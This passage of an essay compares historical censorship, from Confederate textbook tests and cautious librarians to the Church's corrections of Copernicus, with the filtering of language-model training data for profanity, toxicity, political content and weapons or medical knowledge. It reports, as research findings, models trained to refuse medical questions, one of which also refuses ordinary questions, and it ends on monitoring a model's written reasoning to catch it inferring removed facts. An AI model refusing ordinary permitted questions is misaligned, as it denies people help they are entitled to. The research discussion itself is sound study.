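- said that the South had fought to keep its slaves
- described slaveholders as cruel or unjust
- glorified Abraham Lincoln and vilified the Confederate president, Jefferson Davis, unless their conduct before 1865 truly justified it
- left out the South's heroes while giving prominence to the North's.

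Rutherford called this a test of truth and fairness. She warned committees not to reject a book because it omitted somebody's grandfather or took a different view of a general. But most of her tests required a book to reach particular conclusions. A historian who studied the evidence fairly and found that the South had fought to protect slavery would fail.

She backed each conclusion with quotations, most of them from Northerners. The Library of Virginia points out that she quoted no Black people, though she claimed in the pamphlet that slaves were happy and well treated. She also got facts wrong. She argued that the war was not about slavery because the Union had put a slaveholder, Ulysses Grant, in command of its army. Before the war, Grant had freed the only slave he owned, as the historian Brooks Simpson explained in a comment on Civil War Memory.

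Her test about heroes called for additions as well as removals. Confederate organisations also promoted books they liked, including Susan Pendleton Lee's *A School History of the United States* (1895), in which Lee wrote that slaves "were better off than any other menial class in the world". The campaign therefore substituted material on a large scale. Nobody can measure this substitution as precisely as Liu's 88 sections, because rejected books disappeared entirely from the classroom and altered ones might never have appeared in their original form.

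The Daughters' chapter in Greenwood, Mississippi, sent a committee to ask the state textbook commission to remove books the chapter thought unfair. It also lobbied for women to be allowed to sit on the commission. When Roanoke College in Virginia adopted a history by Henry Elson that called the Civil War "The Slaveholders' War", the Daughters' 1911 convention resolved to fight that book and any other it considered unfair to the South. Rutherford later sent hundreds of women into classrooms and school offices with her pamphlet as a checklist, according to the history website Bunk.

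Money was probably the strongest means of control, and it worked before a book reached any pupil. In 1917 the United Daughters of the Confederacy in Arkansas got the publisher of a history by Henry Bourne and Elbert Benton to send them the page proofs. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Lost Cause Myth of the Confederacy* reports that the state's textbook commission then withheld the contract until the publisher had made the corrections the Daughters wanted. This gave publishers a reason to be more careful with later books.

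An official historian before Rutherford had endorsed a series of novels after its publisher agreed to change some statements about the war. The publisher used the endorsement to sell the books but never made the changes, so Rutherford told committees to refuse any book that came with such a promise. She also began a list of condemned and commended books, to appear monthly in the magazine *Confederate Veteran*. The veterans asked librarians to write "Unjust to the South" on the title page of every book that failed her tests.

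Scholars who disagreed risked losing their influence. In 1907 three university and college presidents judged an essay contest for the Daughters and chose an essay that called Robert E. Lee a traitor. One of the judges, Edwin Alderman, replied to the protests that the prize was for an essay and not a eulogy. The Daughters continued the contest with new judges they trusted more.

### Librarians who did not wait for a complaint

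Librarians rarely need to mark or cut a book they disapprove of, because they can choose not to buy it. The library in Concord became notorious for rejecting *Huckleberry Finn*, but most such decisions attract no notice. They are also hard to judge, because no library can afford every book, so a book's absence doesn't prove that a librarian disapproved of it.

Lester Asheim, dean of the library school at the University of Chicago, distinguished selection from censorship by how the librarian approaches a book in his essay *Not Censorship But Selection* (1953). In his view, a selector looks for reasons to keep the book, judges it as a whole, and trusts readers to make up their own minds, while a censor looks for reasons to reject it and may do so over a single passage or something outside the book, such as the author's politics.

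By this standard Rutherford was plainly a censor, since a single sentence about slavery could disqualify a textbook. The Council of Trent's eighth rule is harder to classify, because it required examiners to start from a book's main contents and keep whatever they could, but still protected readers from the rest. Asheim's distinction is clear in theory, but it depends on motives. One librarian might leave out a novel because she thinks it is badly written, and another because she fears complaints from parents. Their shelves would look the same, and the second librarian may well persuade herself that the novel is badly written.

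Marjorie Fiske's *Book Selection and Censorship* (1959) suggested that such caution was common. Fiske and her colleagues interviewed about two hundred librarians and school administrators in California. Many said they believed in the freedom to read. Yet nearly two thirds of the librarians who helped choose books recalled deciding against one because the book or its author was controversial. Nearly a fifth habitually avoided anything that was controversial or that they thought might become so.

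These librarians followed an unwritten rule to avoid whatever somebody might object to. That gave a great deal of power to the most easily offended person they could imagine, even if no such person had complained or existed. Interviews cannot show how many books this kept out, and librarians may have forgotten some decisions or preferred not to mention them. The emperor, the cardinals, the Bowdlers and the Daughters all had some idea of the reader they wanted, but these librarians weren't necessarily trying to improve anyone and may only have wanted to avoid complaints.

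### Could anyone see or challenge the choice?

| Case | Was the chooser named? | Was the list published? | Could anyone appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mengzi jiewen* | Yes, Liu wrote the preface | Readers could compare it with the full text | Only by risking the emperor's anger |
| Roman Index | The committee was, but not the individual examiners | Yes, without reasons | Some authors got a hearing or could correct the book, and readers could ask for permission |
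| *Family Shakespeare* | Not in 1807; only Thomas in 1818 | The editors stated their rule, and readers could compare a full edition | No need, as other editions were on sale |
| *Measuring Rod* | Yes | The tests were, and Rutherford planned monthly lists | The pamphlet offered no procedure |
| California librarians | Seldom | No | Hardly, since nobody announced a decision |

People were no more careful when they signed their names to their decisions. Rutherford signed a pamphlet that contained false claims, while the anonymous readers in Rome followed the strictest procedure of the five. But because those readers were anonymous, an author who suspected that a personal enemy or a rival religious order was behind a decision could not check.

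Publishing the rule also had mixed effects. A reader could not tell from an entry in the Index which passage had given offence. Rutherford gave her reasons in advance, which was more open but also let publishers write books to pass her tests without waiting for a rejection. A powerful buyer may have to refuse fewer books when it states such a rule more clearly.

The available forms of appeal mostly let people seek an exception to the rule, not challenge it. A Catholic scholar could get permission to read a banned book, but Betten regarded the request as a sign that the scholar accepted the Church's position. Ming officials who disputed the rule itself risked punishment. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor threatened to treat anyone who defended passage 4B3 as guilty of insulting the throne, and a minister named Qian Tang defended it anyway.

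Cuts did less harm when readers could still get the complete text. Zhu Di could restore the *Mencius* because his father had never destroyed the full version, and Thomas Bowdler could put back the scenes his sister had found dull because every ordinary edition of Shakespeare contained them. A Californian whose librarian had quietly chosen not to buy a novel might have found it in a bookshop, but only after hearing of it somewhere else.

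## Who decides what is left out of training data?

A corpus holds billions of pages, so nobody can read them one by one as the consultors in Rome read books. Developers rely on blocklists and classifiers, often borrowed from people who made them for another purpose. In China the government sets some of the rules. Elsewhere companies mostly decide for themselves, and many tell outsiders little about how.

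### A word list from a picture library

Staff at Shutterstock, which sells stock photographs, kept a list of words that the site's search box should never suggest as customers type. They shared it online as *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). They chose the words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admitted that the choice was subjective. They invited anyone to use the list or add to it, and it grew to cover 28 languages and variants.

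That question suits a search box, because a customer can still type "sex", which is on the list, and find the pictures even if the box never suggests the word.

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google gave the list a much more powerful role in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They built the C4 corpus from web pages that Common Crawl had collected in April 2019, and removed every page that contained any word on Shutterstock's list. Another of their several cleaning rules removed every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually mean computer code. The researchers wanted text that would help a model translate, summarise and answer questions. They were not trying to improve the model's values, and they removed offensive language for the same reason as code and placeholder text, because they thought it was unlikely to help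 with those tasks.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, recreated C4 with and without the word list. The list reduced the number of pages from 395 million to 365 million, or by about 8%, but the removed pages held 42 billion of the 198 billion tokens, or 21%. On average, a removed page was more than three times as long as a page that stayed. A rule that removes a page for a single match will tend to remove longer pages, because they have more chances to contain a listed word.

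Dodge and colleagues also sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by topic. Sixteen clusters were largely sexual and made up 31% of the pages. Others dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. The researchers advised against using blocklists on web text at all, partly because this blocklist removed writing by some groups of people far more often than writing by others.

By then other developers could download C4 ready-made. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4 supplied 15% of the training mixture for LLaMA, a Meta model whose documentation mentions no filter for toxic text. Shutterstock's judgement about search suggestions therefore shaped part of LLaMA's corpus, whether or not anyone at Meta had considered it. Soldaini and colleagues also included C4 in their own corpus.

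The one-match rule has also been used with a newer list. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model whose training data excludes any document containing a word from this list, which is based partly on Wikipedia's page about Dutch profanity. One of the words is "zak", which can be an insult but also means "bag". According to the notes on the list, it is too strict and will be refined.

Site lists have been reused in a similar way. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) used a blocklist called UT1 to find adult pages. Schools usually use UT1 to control what pupils can open. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, which come from people and automated searches. A maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the list two or three times a week.

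*Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) started from the same list and added any site where the names of dating services or certain forbidden expressions appeared too often, with cut-offs adjusted by hand. The paper accepts the loss of many harmless sites in order to reduce harmful behaviour in the models trained on the corpus. Unlike C4's filtering, this was meant partly to change how a model behaves.

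### The people behind a classifier

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples, so the people who labelled them in effect decide what counts as toxic. The developer still chooses which labels to use and where to set the threshold.

The Dolma corpus shows how these choices combine. Soldaini and colleagues trained two classifiers on the Jigsaw dataset, a public collection of forum comments named after a Google unit. Labellers had marked the comments as toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or hateful towards a group. The first classifier detected hate, and in training it the team counted a comment as harmless if its only label was "obscene". The second detected obscenity. The team scored each sentence with both classifiers and removed sentences that scored too high, so Dolma's filter, unlike C4's, could cut a sentence and keep the rest of the page.

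The Dolma team tried two thresholds for filtering out hateful text. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and a threshold of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. Small test models generally did better on the more heavily filtered text. The team chose 0.4 anyway, because the stricter setting would have left them short of their target of two to three trillion tokens. The amount of hateful text left in Dolma therefore depended partly on how many web pages the team had downloaded.

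*Apertus* (2025) describes a different rule, which removes the 5% of documents in each language with the highest toxicity scores. The rule is easy to understand, but it removes the same share however much toxic text a language has. The filter will therefore discard mild pages in a language where most pages are polite and keep a lot of abuse in a language where most are abusive.

Some classifiers are built to match another classifier's judgments. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes one trained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples to match Perspective API, a service that scores text for toxicity. The developers tested it by comparing its scores with Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. If Perspective misjudged some kind of sentence, this test would not reveal the same mistake in the new classifier.

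For *HateBERT* (2020), Caselli, Basile and colleagues relied on decisions by the managers of Reddit, a discussion site, to ban some of its communities. The researchers found lists of these communities in the administrators' announcements and on Wikipedia, and picked those banned for harassment, hatred or incitement to violence. They then continued training BERT, an older language model from Google, on posts from the communities they had picked, so that it would handle abusive language better.

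The resulting model still needed labelled examples before it could separate acceptable from unacceptable text, and the results depended on what the labellers looked for. In one set of 13,240 tweets, labellers marked 4,400 when they looked for offensive language and 2,749 when they looked for abusive language. A developer who filtered for offence would therefore remove 60% more of these tweets than one who filtered for abuse, even before either set a filtering threshold.

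In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) checked the filters' decisions by asking two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from the web. The students could also describe the harm that might follow from keeping or removing a sentence. They would have kept 88.5% of what four filters had flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine the blood clots inside, and one student objected that people with warts would lose useful information.

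The researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the 88.5% isn't an estimate of over-removal in a whole corpus. The panel was also very small, with only two students. They gave the same verdict on 85% of the sentences, but their reasons could conflict. They wanted some advertisements for sex work removed because these treated women as objects, and others kept because sex workers might otherwise disappear from the data.

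The students' instructions probably made them more lenient too. An annotator applying labels such as "toxic" and "insult" records only what is wrong with a text, much as Asheim's censor looks for reasons to reject a book. Someone who also has to consider what a reader would lose is closer to Asheim's selector, who looks for reasons to keep it.

### What developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier found their 55 technical reports mainly through public rankings of language models, and searched each for an account of how the developers had kept harmful text out. They sorted what they found into eight strategies. The table shows the number of models they listed under each strategy, with closely related models counted as one. A model can appear in more than one row. The last column is an inference from how each strategy works.

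| Strategy | Models listed | Who in effect decides |
|---|---|---|
| Use only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia | 7 | The editors of those sources |
| Pick pages by a simple rule, such as links that Reddit users liked | 5 | The users |
| Keep pages that resemble trusted text | 5 | Whoever chose the trusted text |
| Toxicity classifier | 4 | The labellers |
| Word lists and similar rules | 3 | The people who wrote the lists |
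| Blocklist of sites | 1 | The people who maintain it |
| Involve people while building the dataset | 3 | The participants |
| Follow the developer's own safety policy | 4 | The developer's staff |
| No strategy mentioned | 10 | Unknown |

The developers of the ROOTS corpus involved more people than usual in choosing its contents by holding events where groups of language researchers proposed sites to include. Most developers have instead become less open. Stranisci and Hardmeier describe three periods: at first developers gave harmful text little thought, then some published both their filters and the results, and recently most have published neither. The report on Google's Gemma models, for instance, mentions rules and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content but does not identify them.

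Soldaini and colleagues reviewed the documentation of several leading models and found similar gaps:

- OpenAI reported that it had removed documents that broke its usage policies, including erotic content, from GPT-4's training data. It said it had used word lists and classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier nevertheless put GPT-4 among the models with no strategy mentioned, so their count of ten may be slightly too high.
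- Google said it had used Perspective API to identify toxic text for PaLM 2, but not what score counted as toxic or how much text it removed.
- Meta appears not to have filtered Llama 2's corpus for toxicity, and to have left the problem to later training.
- About the data behind Anthropic's Claude, they knew "next to nothing".

Outsiders therefore could not see which words were on a commercial model's filter list, what threshold its classifier used, or which pages either had removed. Neither review records who approved a filter. Both cover models from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show what the same companies disclose about their current models.

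Soldaini and colleagues gave far more detail about their own corpus. They named the two researchers who developed the toxicity filter, Khyathi Chandu and Aakanksha Naik. They published the software and a list of 26,123 Reddit communities they had excluded. Staff throughout the Allen Institute for AI could follow most major decisions, except some on matters such as law and funding. The team also promised a way for people to ask for their data to be removed. That does not help a writer whose harmless page the filter discarded. The writer would want the page put back, and would first have to discover that it was missing.

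### Rules set by a state

In August 2023 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, enacted provisional rules for generative AI. Ball and Hackemann (2026) report in *Position* that what a model writes must agree with "socialist core values". It must not damage the nation's image or incite people to overthrow the socialist system.

These requirements apply to a model's answers, so a company has to work out for itself what to remove from the training data. According to a 2024 *Financial Times* article cited by Ball and Hackemann, companies start by filtering out problematic information and building a database of forbidden keywords, including terms connected with subverting state power. The technique is the same as C4's word list, but here a government has set the purpose and can punish a company that gets it wrong.

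The regulator also checks the results. It reportedly requires companies to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse to answer. About half of the refusal questions concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. A company expecting this test has good reason to remove more than the rules require, much as American publishers had good reason to satisfy the United Daughters of the Confederacy in advance.

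The state supplies text as well. The *People's Daily*, the party's official newspaper, has developed a "mainstream values corpus" of material that party leaders consider safe for training. In 2023 the authorities also blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Together, these measures make outside data harder to get and offer approved data in its place. It is hard to judge how far this substitution has gone without knowing how many companies train on the official corpus and how much other text they use with it.

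### Can the same methods serve a censor?

Ball and Hackemann argue that China is one case of a general problem. Alignment methods, by which they mean all techniques for making a model behave as people intend, work equally well for good and bad intentions. If labellers mark criticism of a government instead of insults, the same training procedure will produce a filter for dissent. Researchers who improve these methods to prevent harm are therefore also improving them for censors.

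Filtering before pretraining is the hardest of these methods to misuse. It requires control of the whole training process, expert staff and enormous computing power, so mainly large developers and governments that can give them orders are able to do it. Ball and Hackemann also think it has the deepest effect, because a model cannot repeat a fact that was missing from its training data unless somebody supplies the fact later. Developers can remove a named event with keywords, but they need a classifier to remove a point of view, and classifiers are getting better and easier to build.

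Every filter suppresses something, so Ball and Hackemann distinguish misuse from ordinary filtering. They count a use as misuse if it either violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, freedom of thought and access to information, or serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of billions of users, who cannot see or challenge the decision.

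Removing every mention of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre would clearly meet the first condition. Secretly removing criticism of the developer's own products would meet the second. C4's word list is harder to classify. Most users of models trained on C4 had no way to see or challenge the list, but it served nobody's private interest, and the researchers published it. The first condition also has difficult cases, because the Universal Declaration of Human Rights allows laws to limit these freedoms to protect other people's rights and public order, and governments that censor tend to claim they are doing so for those reasons.

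The best reply to Ball and Hackemann is that refusing to filter is also a choice. The web over-represents people who publish a lot and whose pages are easy to collect. Dodge and colleagues estimated that 51.3% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States, and that India, which has tens of millions of English speakers, hosted only 3.4% as many. Pages are often hosted far from their authors, so this is a rough measure, but a word list can't have caused most of a gap that size. Chinese censorship also affects the Chinese text available to foreign developers, as Ball and Hackemann themselves point out, so a developer who uses that text unfiltered passes on some of the censor's decisions.

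Some removals also prevent serious harm. Many people who oppose censorship would still defend O'Brien and colleagues' filter for knowledge related to biological weapons, even though it restricts access to information. Ball and Hackemann call alignment research "necessary to prevent serious harm" and don't want it to stop. They ask for better auditing, public education and competition between different models.

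The reply defends filtering well but gives little reason to keep the filter's details secret. A developer can usually publish its rule, its threshold and the share of text removed without weakening the filter. A list of terms for finding weapons research may be an exception, since it could help someone with bad intentions find that research, but an independent auditor could still inspect it.

Competition among developers would help, as rival editions of Shakespeare helped readers who disliked the Bowdlers' version. It would help less if developers started from the same filtered text, such as C4, which is in both LLaMA's training data and Dolma.

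## Does removal leave a lasting gap in knowledge?

People who remove text often hope that readers will never learn what it contained. But owners may ignore an order to cut their books, and readers may find the missing text elsewhere or work it out from what is left. Historians can seldom measure any of this. Copernicus's *De revolutionibus* is an exception because the Catholic Church specified the changes it wanted and hundreds of copies survive. Language model researchers can run a cleaner test by training one model with the text and another without it.

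### Ten corrections to Copernicus

Nicolaus Copernicus argued in *De revolutionibus* (1543) that the Earth spins and travels round the sun. The Catholic Church took no action against the book for more than seventy years. Many astronomers used it only to calculate the positions of the planets. Andreas Osiander, a Lutheran clergyman who oversaw the last stages of printing, had encouraged this in an unsigned foreword, where he warned that the book's hypotheses "need not be true nor even probable". The astronomer Johannes Kepler exposed him as the foreword's author in 1609. Kepler and Galileo argued that the Earth really moves, and that readers need not take the Bible literally on the subject. On 5 March 1616 the Congregation of the Index suspended the book "until corrected".

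Owen Gingerich's *The Censorship of Copernicus' De revolutionibus* (1981) summarises an internal report, probably by Cardinal Bonifacio Caetani, that explains why the Congregation did not ban *De revolutionibus* outright. The Church needed astronomy for its calendar, and the book contained useful observations. Removing the Earth's motion entirely would have destroyed Copernicus's system. As a middle way, the report recommended rewording the passages that presented the motion as a fact so that they presented it as a hypothesis.

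In 1620 the Congregation published ten changes, which owners were supposed to make by hand in their own copies. The University of Rochester has a corrected copy of the second edition, printed in 1566, and translates several of them:

| Place | Copernicus | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Preface | Dismisses critics who twist Scripture against him, and mocks a Church Father who thought the Earth was flat | Nothing |
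| Book 1, chapter 5 | The question of the Earth's place is unsolved and deserves attention | It makes no difference where the Earth is, as long as the calculations fit what people see in the sky |
| Book 1, end of chapter 10 | Praises the vast system as "the divine handiwork of the most excellent Almighty" | Nothing |
| Book 1, title of chapter 11 | "On the explication of the three-fold Motion of the Earth" | "On the Hypothesis of the Three-fold Motion of the Earth and its Explication" |

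A reader of a fully corrected copy of Copernicus's book could still learn the whole sun-centred system. The copy kept the diagram of the planets circling the sun and the technical astronomy, which takes up more than nine tenths of the book according to a review in the London Review of Books. The reader would not see Copernicus's confidence that the system was true. The Congregation often replaced wording, and it was trying to change what readers believed about the theory without stopping them from learning it.

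The decree did allow one large cut. Chapter 8 of the first book answers the ancient arguments against a moving Earth, and the Congregation said it could be removed entirely or kept with changes that made Copernicus sound less certain. Gingerich found the whole chapter removed from only one copy, in Cremona.

### Counting the corrected copies

Gingerich, an astronomer and historian at Harvard, spent about thirty years tracking down copies of the first two editions. Because the decree was so specific, he could check the relevant pages of a copy to see whether its owner had obeyed. Copies may have moved since 1620, so he used names, stamps and other evidence of ownership to work out where most copies had been at the time.

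Gingerich's finished census covers 277 copies of the first edition and 324 of the second, according to a press release published by SpaceNews. Owners had corrected about 60% of the copies that were in Italy when the decree appeared, and almost none of those elsewhere. In an earlier count of about 400 copies then in Europe, Gingerich had found 33 corrected, or one in twelve. The 601 copies in the census are about half of those printed, so if owners were more likely to throw away a defaced book than a clean one, the original share of corrected copies was somewhat higher.

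Many Catholic owners did not make the required corrections. Gingerich found no corrected copies in Spain or Portugal. Juan de Pineda, who edited the Spanish version of the Index, cut an essay by Copernicus's pupil Rheticus out of his own copy because his Index prohibited it, but he left Copernicus's text unchanged. Many of the French copies were in Jesuit libraries, and few of those were corrected. Gingerich suggests that the Jesuits regarded the Index as the business of a rival order, the Dominicans. But Tomczak's *Censored Copernicus* describes a copy from a Jesuit college, now in Poznań, Poland, in which someone made every required change and wrote on the title page that the book was therefore permitted.

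Even a corrected copy could still be readable. Galileo crossed out the forbidden words in his own copy with strokes so thin that anyone could read the text beneath, which Tomczak calls "simulated censorship". In a copy at the Lincei Academy in Rome, the corrections almost seem to draw attention to the original wording. The London Review of Books reports that very few owners made the passages unreadable by inking them out or pasting paper over them. The 60% therefore measures how many Italian owners outwardly complied, and a much smaller share could no longer read what Copernicus had written.

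Gingerich concludes that the censorship did little to stop the theory and probably gave it publicity. When the Church put one of Kepler's books on the Index in 1619, a correspondent in Venice assured him that Italians would read it more attentively as a result. Reactance theory would predict the same, though a single friendly letter is weak evidence. Gingerich thinks that Galileo's trial, about a dozen years after the corrections, did far more damage to science in Italy. Unlike a correction to an existing book, a trial could frighten people out of writing new ones.

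The restrictions lasted much longer than the controversy among astronomers. According to the Vatican Observatory, a decree under Pope Pius VII lifted the remaining prohibitions in 1820, after a priest named Giuseppe Settele appealed for permission to print an astronomy textbook that referred to the Earth's motion. Gingerich dates the removal of *De revolutionibus* from the Index to 1835. The page *De revolutionibus* on copernicus.torun.pl dates the end of the ban to 1822 and gives the ban as the reason no new edition appeared between 1617 and the later nineteenth century. The ban can be only part of the reason, because the 1617 edition was printed in Amsterdam, where Rome had no authority over printers.

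### The poems at the back of Martial

Lord Byron made fun of another kind of failed removal in the first canto of *Don Juan* (1819). Juan's mother wants him to have a strictly moral education, so she checks everything his tutors teach him. He reads the Roman poet Martial, who wrote many obscene epigrams, in an edition "Expurgated by learned men". The editors have taken out the worst poems but, out of pity for the mutilated poet, have printed them all together in an appendix, "Which saves, in fact, the trouble of an index".

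Byron added a note insisting that there was an edition of Martial with the obscene epigrams gathered at the back. The editor of the Project Gutenberg text identifies one printed in Amsterdam in 1701, where they fill 55 pages. It followed the example of a 1680 edition in the Delphin series, which French scholars had prepared for the king's heir. An old biographical dictionary calls the arrangement "a strange absurdity" in its entry *Martialis, Marcus Valerius*.

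Moving the objectionable poems to the back of the book did have some uses. Scholars got the complete text, and teachers could keep a class to the front. The University of Oxford's *Epigrams* suggests that the arrangement may also have protected the naturalist Martin Lister from objections when he gave the university a copy of the 1680 edition. But it also let a curious schoolboy find the poems his elders had worried about without searching through hundreds of harmless ones.

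Filtering a corpus for dangerous knowledge produces a similar collection, because the filter separates the dangerous text from the rest. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and the software for their biology filter, but withheld the removed documents as a precaution.

### A fall of one third

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment at Anthropic with text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, using the same number of documents for both models in a pair, but first used a classifier to remove harmful documents from the second model's corpus. They then gave both models multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a public test of knowledge related to such weapons.

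The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Blind guessing would score about 25%, so Chen and colleagues compared how far each model was above that level:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The reported 33% relative fall means that the filter removed a third of the measurable knowledge. The unfiltered model scored low to begin with, so the test had little room to show a larger effect. Scores on general knowledge, ordinary chemistry and biology, prose and code did not fall significantly. Mathematics results were noisier, improving at some thresholds and worsening at others.

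The team had no labelled documents for choosing a classifier, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from a written description of harm, classified these most accurately, but it cost too much to run on a whole corpus, so the team trained a much smaller model to do the job. They also tried a two-step filter that used both models, but a model trained on the filtered text did slightly better on tests of weapons knowledge than one trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the invented examples that Sonnet had classified well. A filter's score on a set of examples is a poor substitute for training a model on the filtered text and testing it.

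Chen and colleagues did not test whether further training or a well-informed prompt could restore what the model had lost, but O'Brien and colleagues published an experiment on both questions the same month.

### How long the gap lasted

O'Brien and colleagues saved computing power by running their biology filter's classifier only on documents that a blocklist had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. They preferred removing too much to removing too little, and their strictest version discarded every flagged document, a little under a tenth of the total. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 550 billion tokens each.

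The researchers found that a model could get 46% of the biology questions in WMDP right just by choosing the longest answer. This was a serious problem because their unfiltered model scored only about 50%. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a set of 1,076 questions in which the model never saw the options side by side, and measured the probability the model assigned to each option separately. On this second set, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the 868 questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model but still showed some ability, which may have been skill at multiple-choice tests. The filter did not noticeably lower scores on subjects other than biology.

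The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by training them on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The gap remained through 10,000 training steps, whereas safeguards added in post-training have usually failed within a few hundred. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's internal processing when it meets harmful text. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but soon wore off with further training on harmless Wikipedia articles. The filtered models learned no dangerous biology from those articles, as one would expect if they had none to recover.

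The further training used less than a thousandth as much text as the original training, and O'Brien and colleagues accept that this was not much in absolute terms. They think finding good enough text would be the harder problem for someone with bad intentions. The experiment shows that the gap was harder to fill than earlier safeguards were to undo, but it cannot show that the gap was permanent.

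The researchers also had another language model rewrite the removed biology with false information, subtly in one version and so heavily in another that any reader would notice. They mixed these documents into the midtraining text, hoping to make the missing knowledge even harder to learn. They found no convincing benefit over removal alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because text that merely sounded like biology made the models better at guessing. The researchers also suspect that the thousands of documents did not teach the models any coherent false belief because each was falsified separately.

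### Why the gap grew with scale

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text from a corpus and wanted to know whether the effect would hold for larger models. They trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters and measured each one's loss on medical articles, where a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. Then they asked how much computing power a model trained on the unfiltered corpus would have needed to reach the same loss.

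For the largest model, replacing medical tokens with a blank caused a reported 7,000-fold slowdown, meaning that an unfiltered model could reach the same loss on medical text with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents caused a slowdown of only about 30-fold. Loss falls slowly as computing power increases, so a small difference in loss can correspond to a very large difference in computing power, and the 7,000-fold figure does not mean that the model knew a seven-thousandth as much medicine.

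The slowdown was larger for larger models because their loss on medical text fell more gradually with extra computing power when the text had been through a filter. A simplified version of the curves shows how this works. Suppose that the loss of an unfiltered model trained with computing power *C* is *A·C*^(−α), and that of a filtered model is *B·C*^(−β), where β is smaller than α. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of computing power gives

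slowdown = (*B*/*A*)^(1/α) · *C*^(1 − β/α).

The last exponent is positive, so the slowdown grows with *C*. If β were half of α, a hundred times more computing power would multiply the slowdown by ten. The slowdown probably grows because a larger training run gives an unfiltered model much more medical text, while a filtered model gets only the little that the classifier missed.

Other tests also showed the loss. The largest models trained on filtered tokens scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. A language model acting as judge rated their free-form answers to common health questions at least ten times worse for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Some answers were circular, and one said that bone cysts were a type of bacteria caused by bacteria.

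Yet these models could still tell medicine from other subjects almost as well as the unfiltered model could. Rathi and Radford used this ability to train them to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with medical tokens removed learned this better than the unfiltered model and refused about twice as many medical questions. A model trained with whole documents removed refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered models learned to distinguish words they had trained on from words they had not. These models were much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, so they seem to have been able to identify medical text without having learned much about medicine.

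Two of Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the gap might not keep growing. First, the filter became much less effective when they deliberately corrupted a few of the classifier's labels. Lowering the threshold to remove more text could make up for a poor classifier, but it somewhat harmed everything else the model learned. Second, larger filtered models needed less further training on medical articles, as a share of their original training, to catch up with an unfiltered model. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from the few samples that slip through, in which case filtering would become less effective again at very large scales.

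### Why a filter might remove little skill

A filter may also reduce a model's knowledge much less than its makers hoped. Suppose a developer removes cyberattack material from the training data of a very capable model. The filtered model scores 80% on a hacking test, compared with 90% for an unfiltered version and 30% for the developer's previous model.

The removal would have undone only a sixth of the improvement over the earlier model. But the share of tasks that the model failed would have doubled, from 10% to 20%, and the extra failures might be among the hardest and most dangerous tasks. Even so, a model that passes four fifths of a hacking test does not have the kind of gap in its knowledge of hacking that Rathi and Radford's models had in medicine.

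One possible explanation is that the filter missed a lot or removed only a narrow set of documents. Another, which Rathi and Radford feared, is that a very capable model can learn from whatever slips through. A third, which seems at least as likely, is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary skills. Someone who understands how programs handle memory, how computers on a network identify each other and how to find a bug already knows much of what an attacker needs. A developer who wants to sell a model that writes software cannot remove those subjects. Medicine and biology have more facts that a reader either has or hasn't met, such as the result of a particular experiment.

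To distinguish between these explanations, the developer would have to train several versions of the model with increasing amounts of security text removed. If the score fell steadily towards zero, the original filter had been too narrow. If the score levelled off while still high and general programming ability stayed intact, the model was getting its security skills from the text that remained.

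### What can refill a gap

A model can infer missing facts from the remaining text more easily in some subjects than in others. Suppose a filter removed every statement that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. A model could still work this out if it had learned that air is thinner at altitude and that liquids boil more easily under lower pressure. It could not work out the date of a forgotten treaty this way. A filter that looks for text about a subject will also miss text that helps with the subject without mentioning it. Rathi and Radford make this point about their own classifier, which recognised medical knowledge but not everything that makes a model better at medicine. Models trained only on old text raise the same question on a larger scale, since their developers leave out everything discovered later.

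However, the process of refilling a gap by inference can be visible, because many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Rathi and Radford point out that a model that has to reason its way to a forbidden fact will write much more about it than one that remembers it. That would give a monitoring program more chances to notice.

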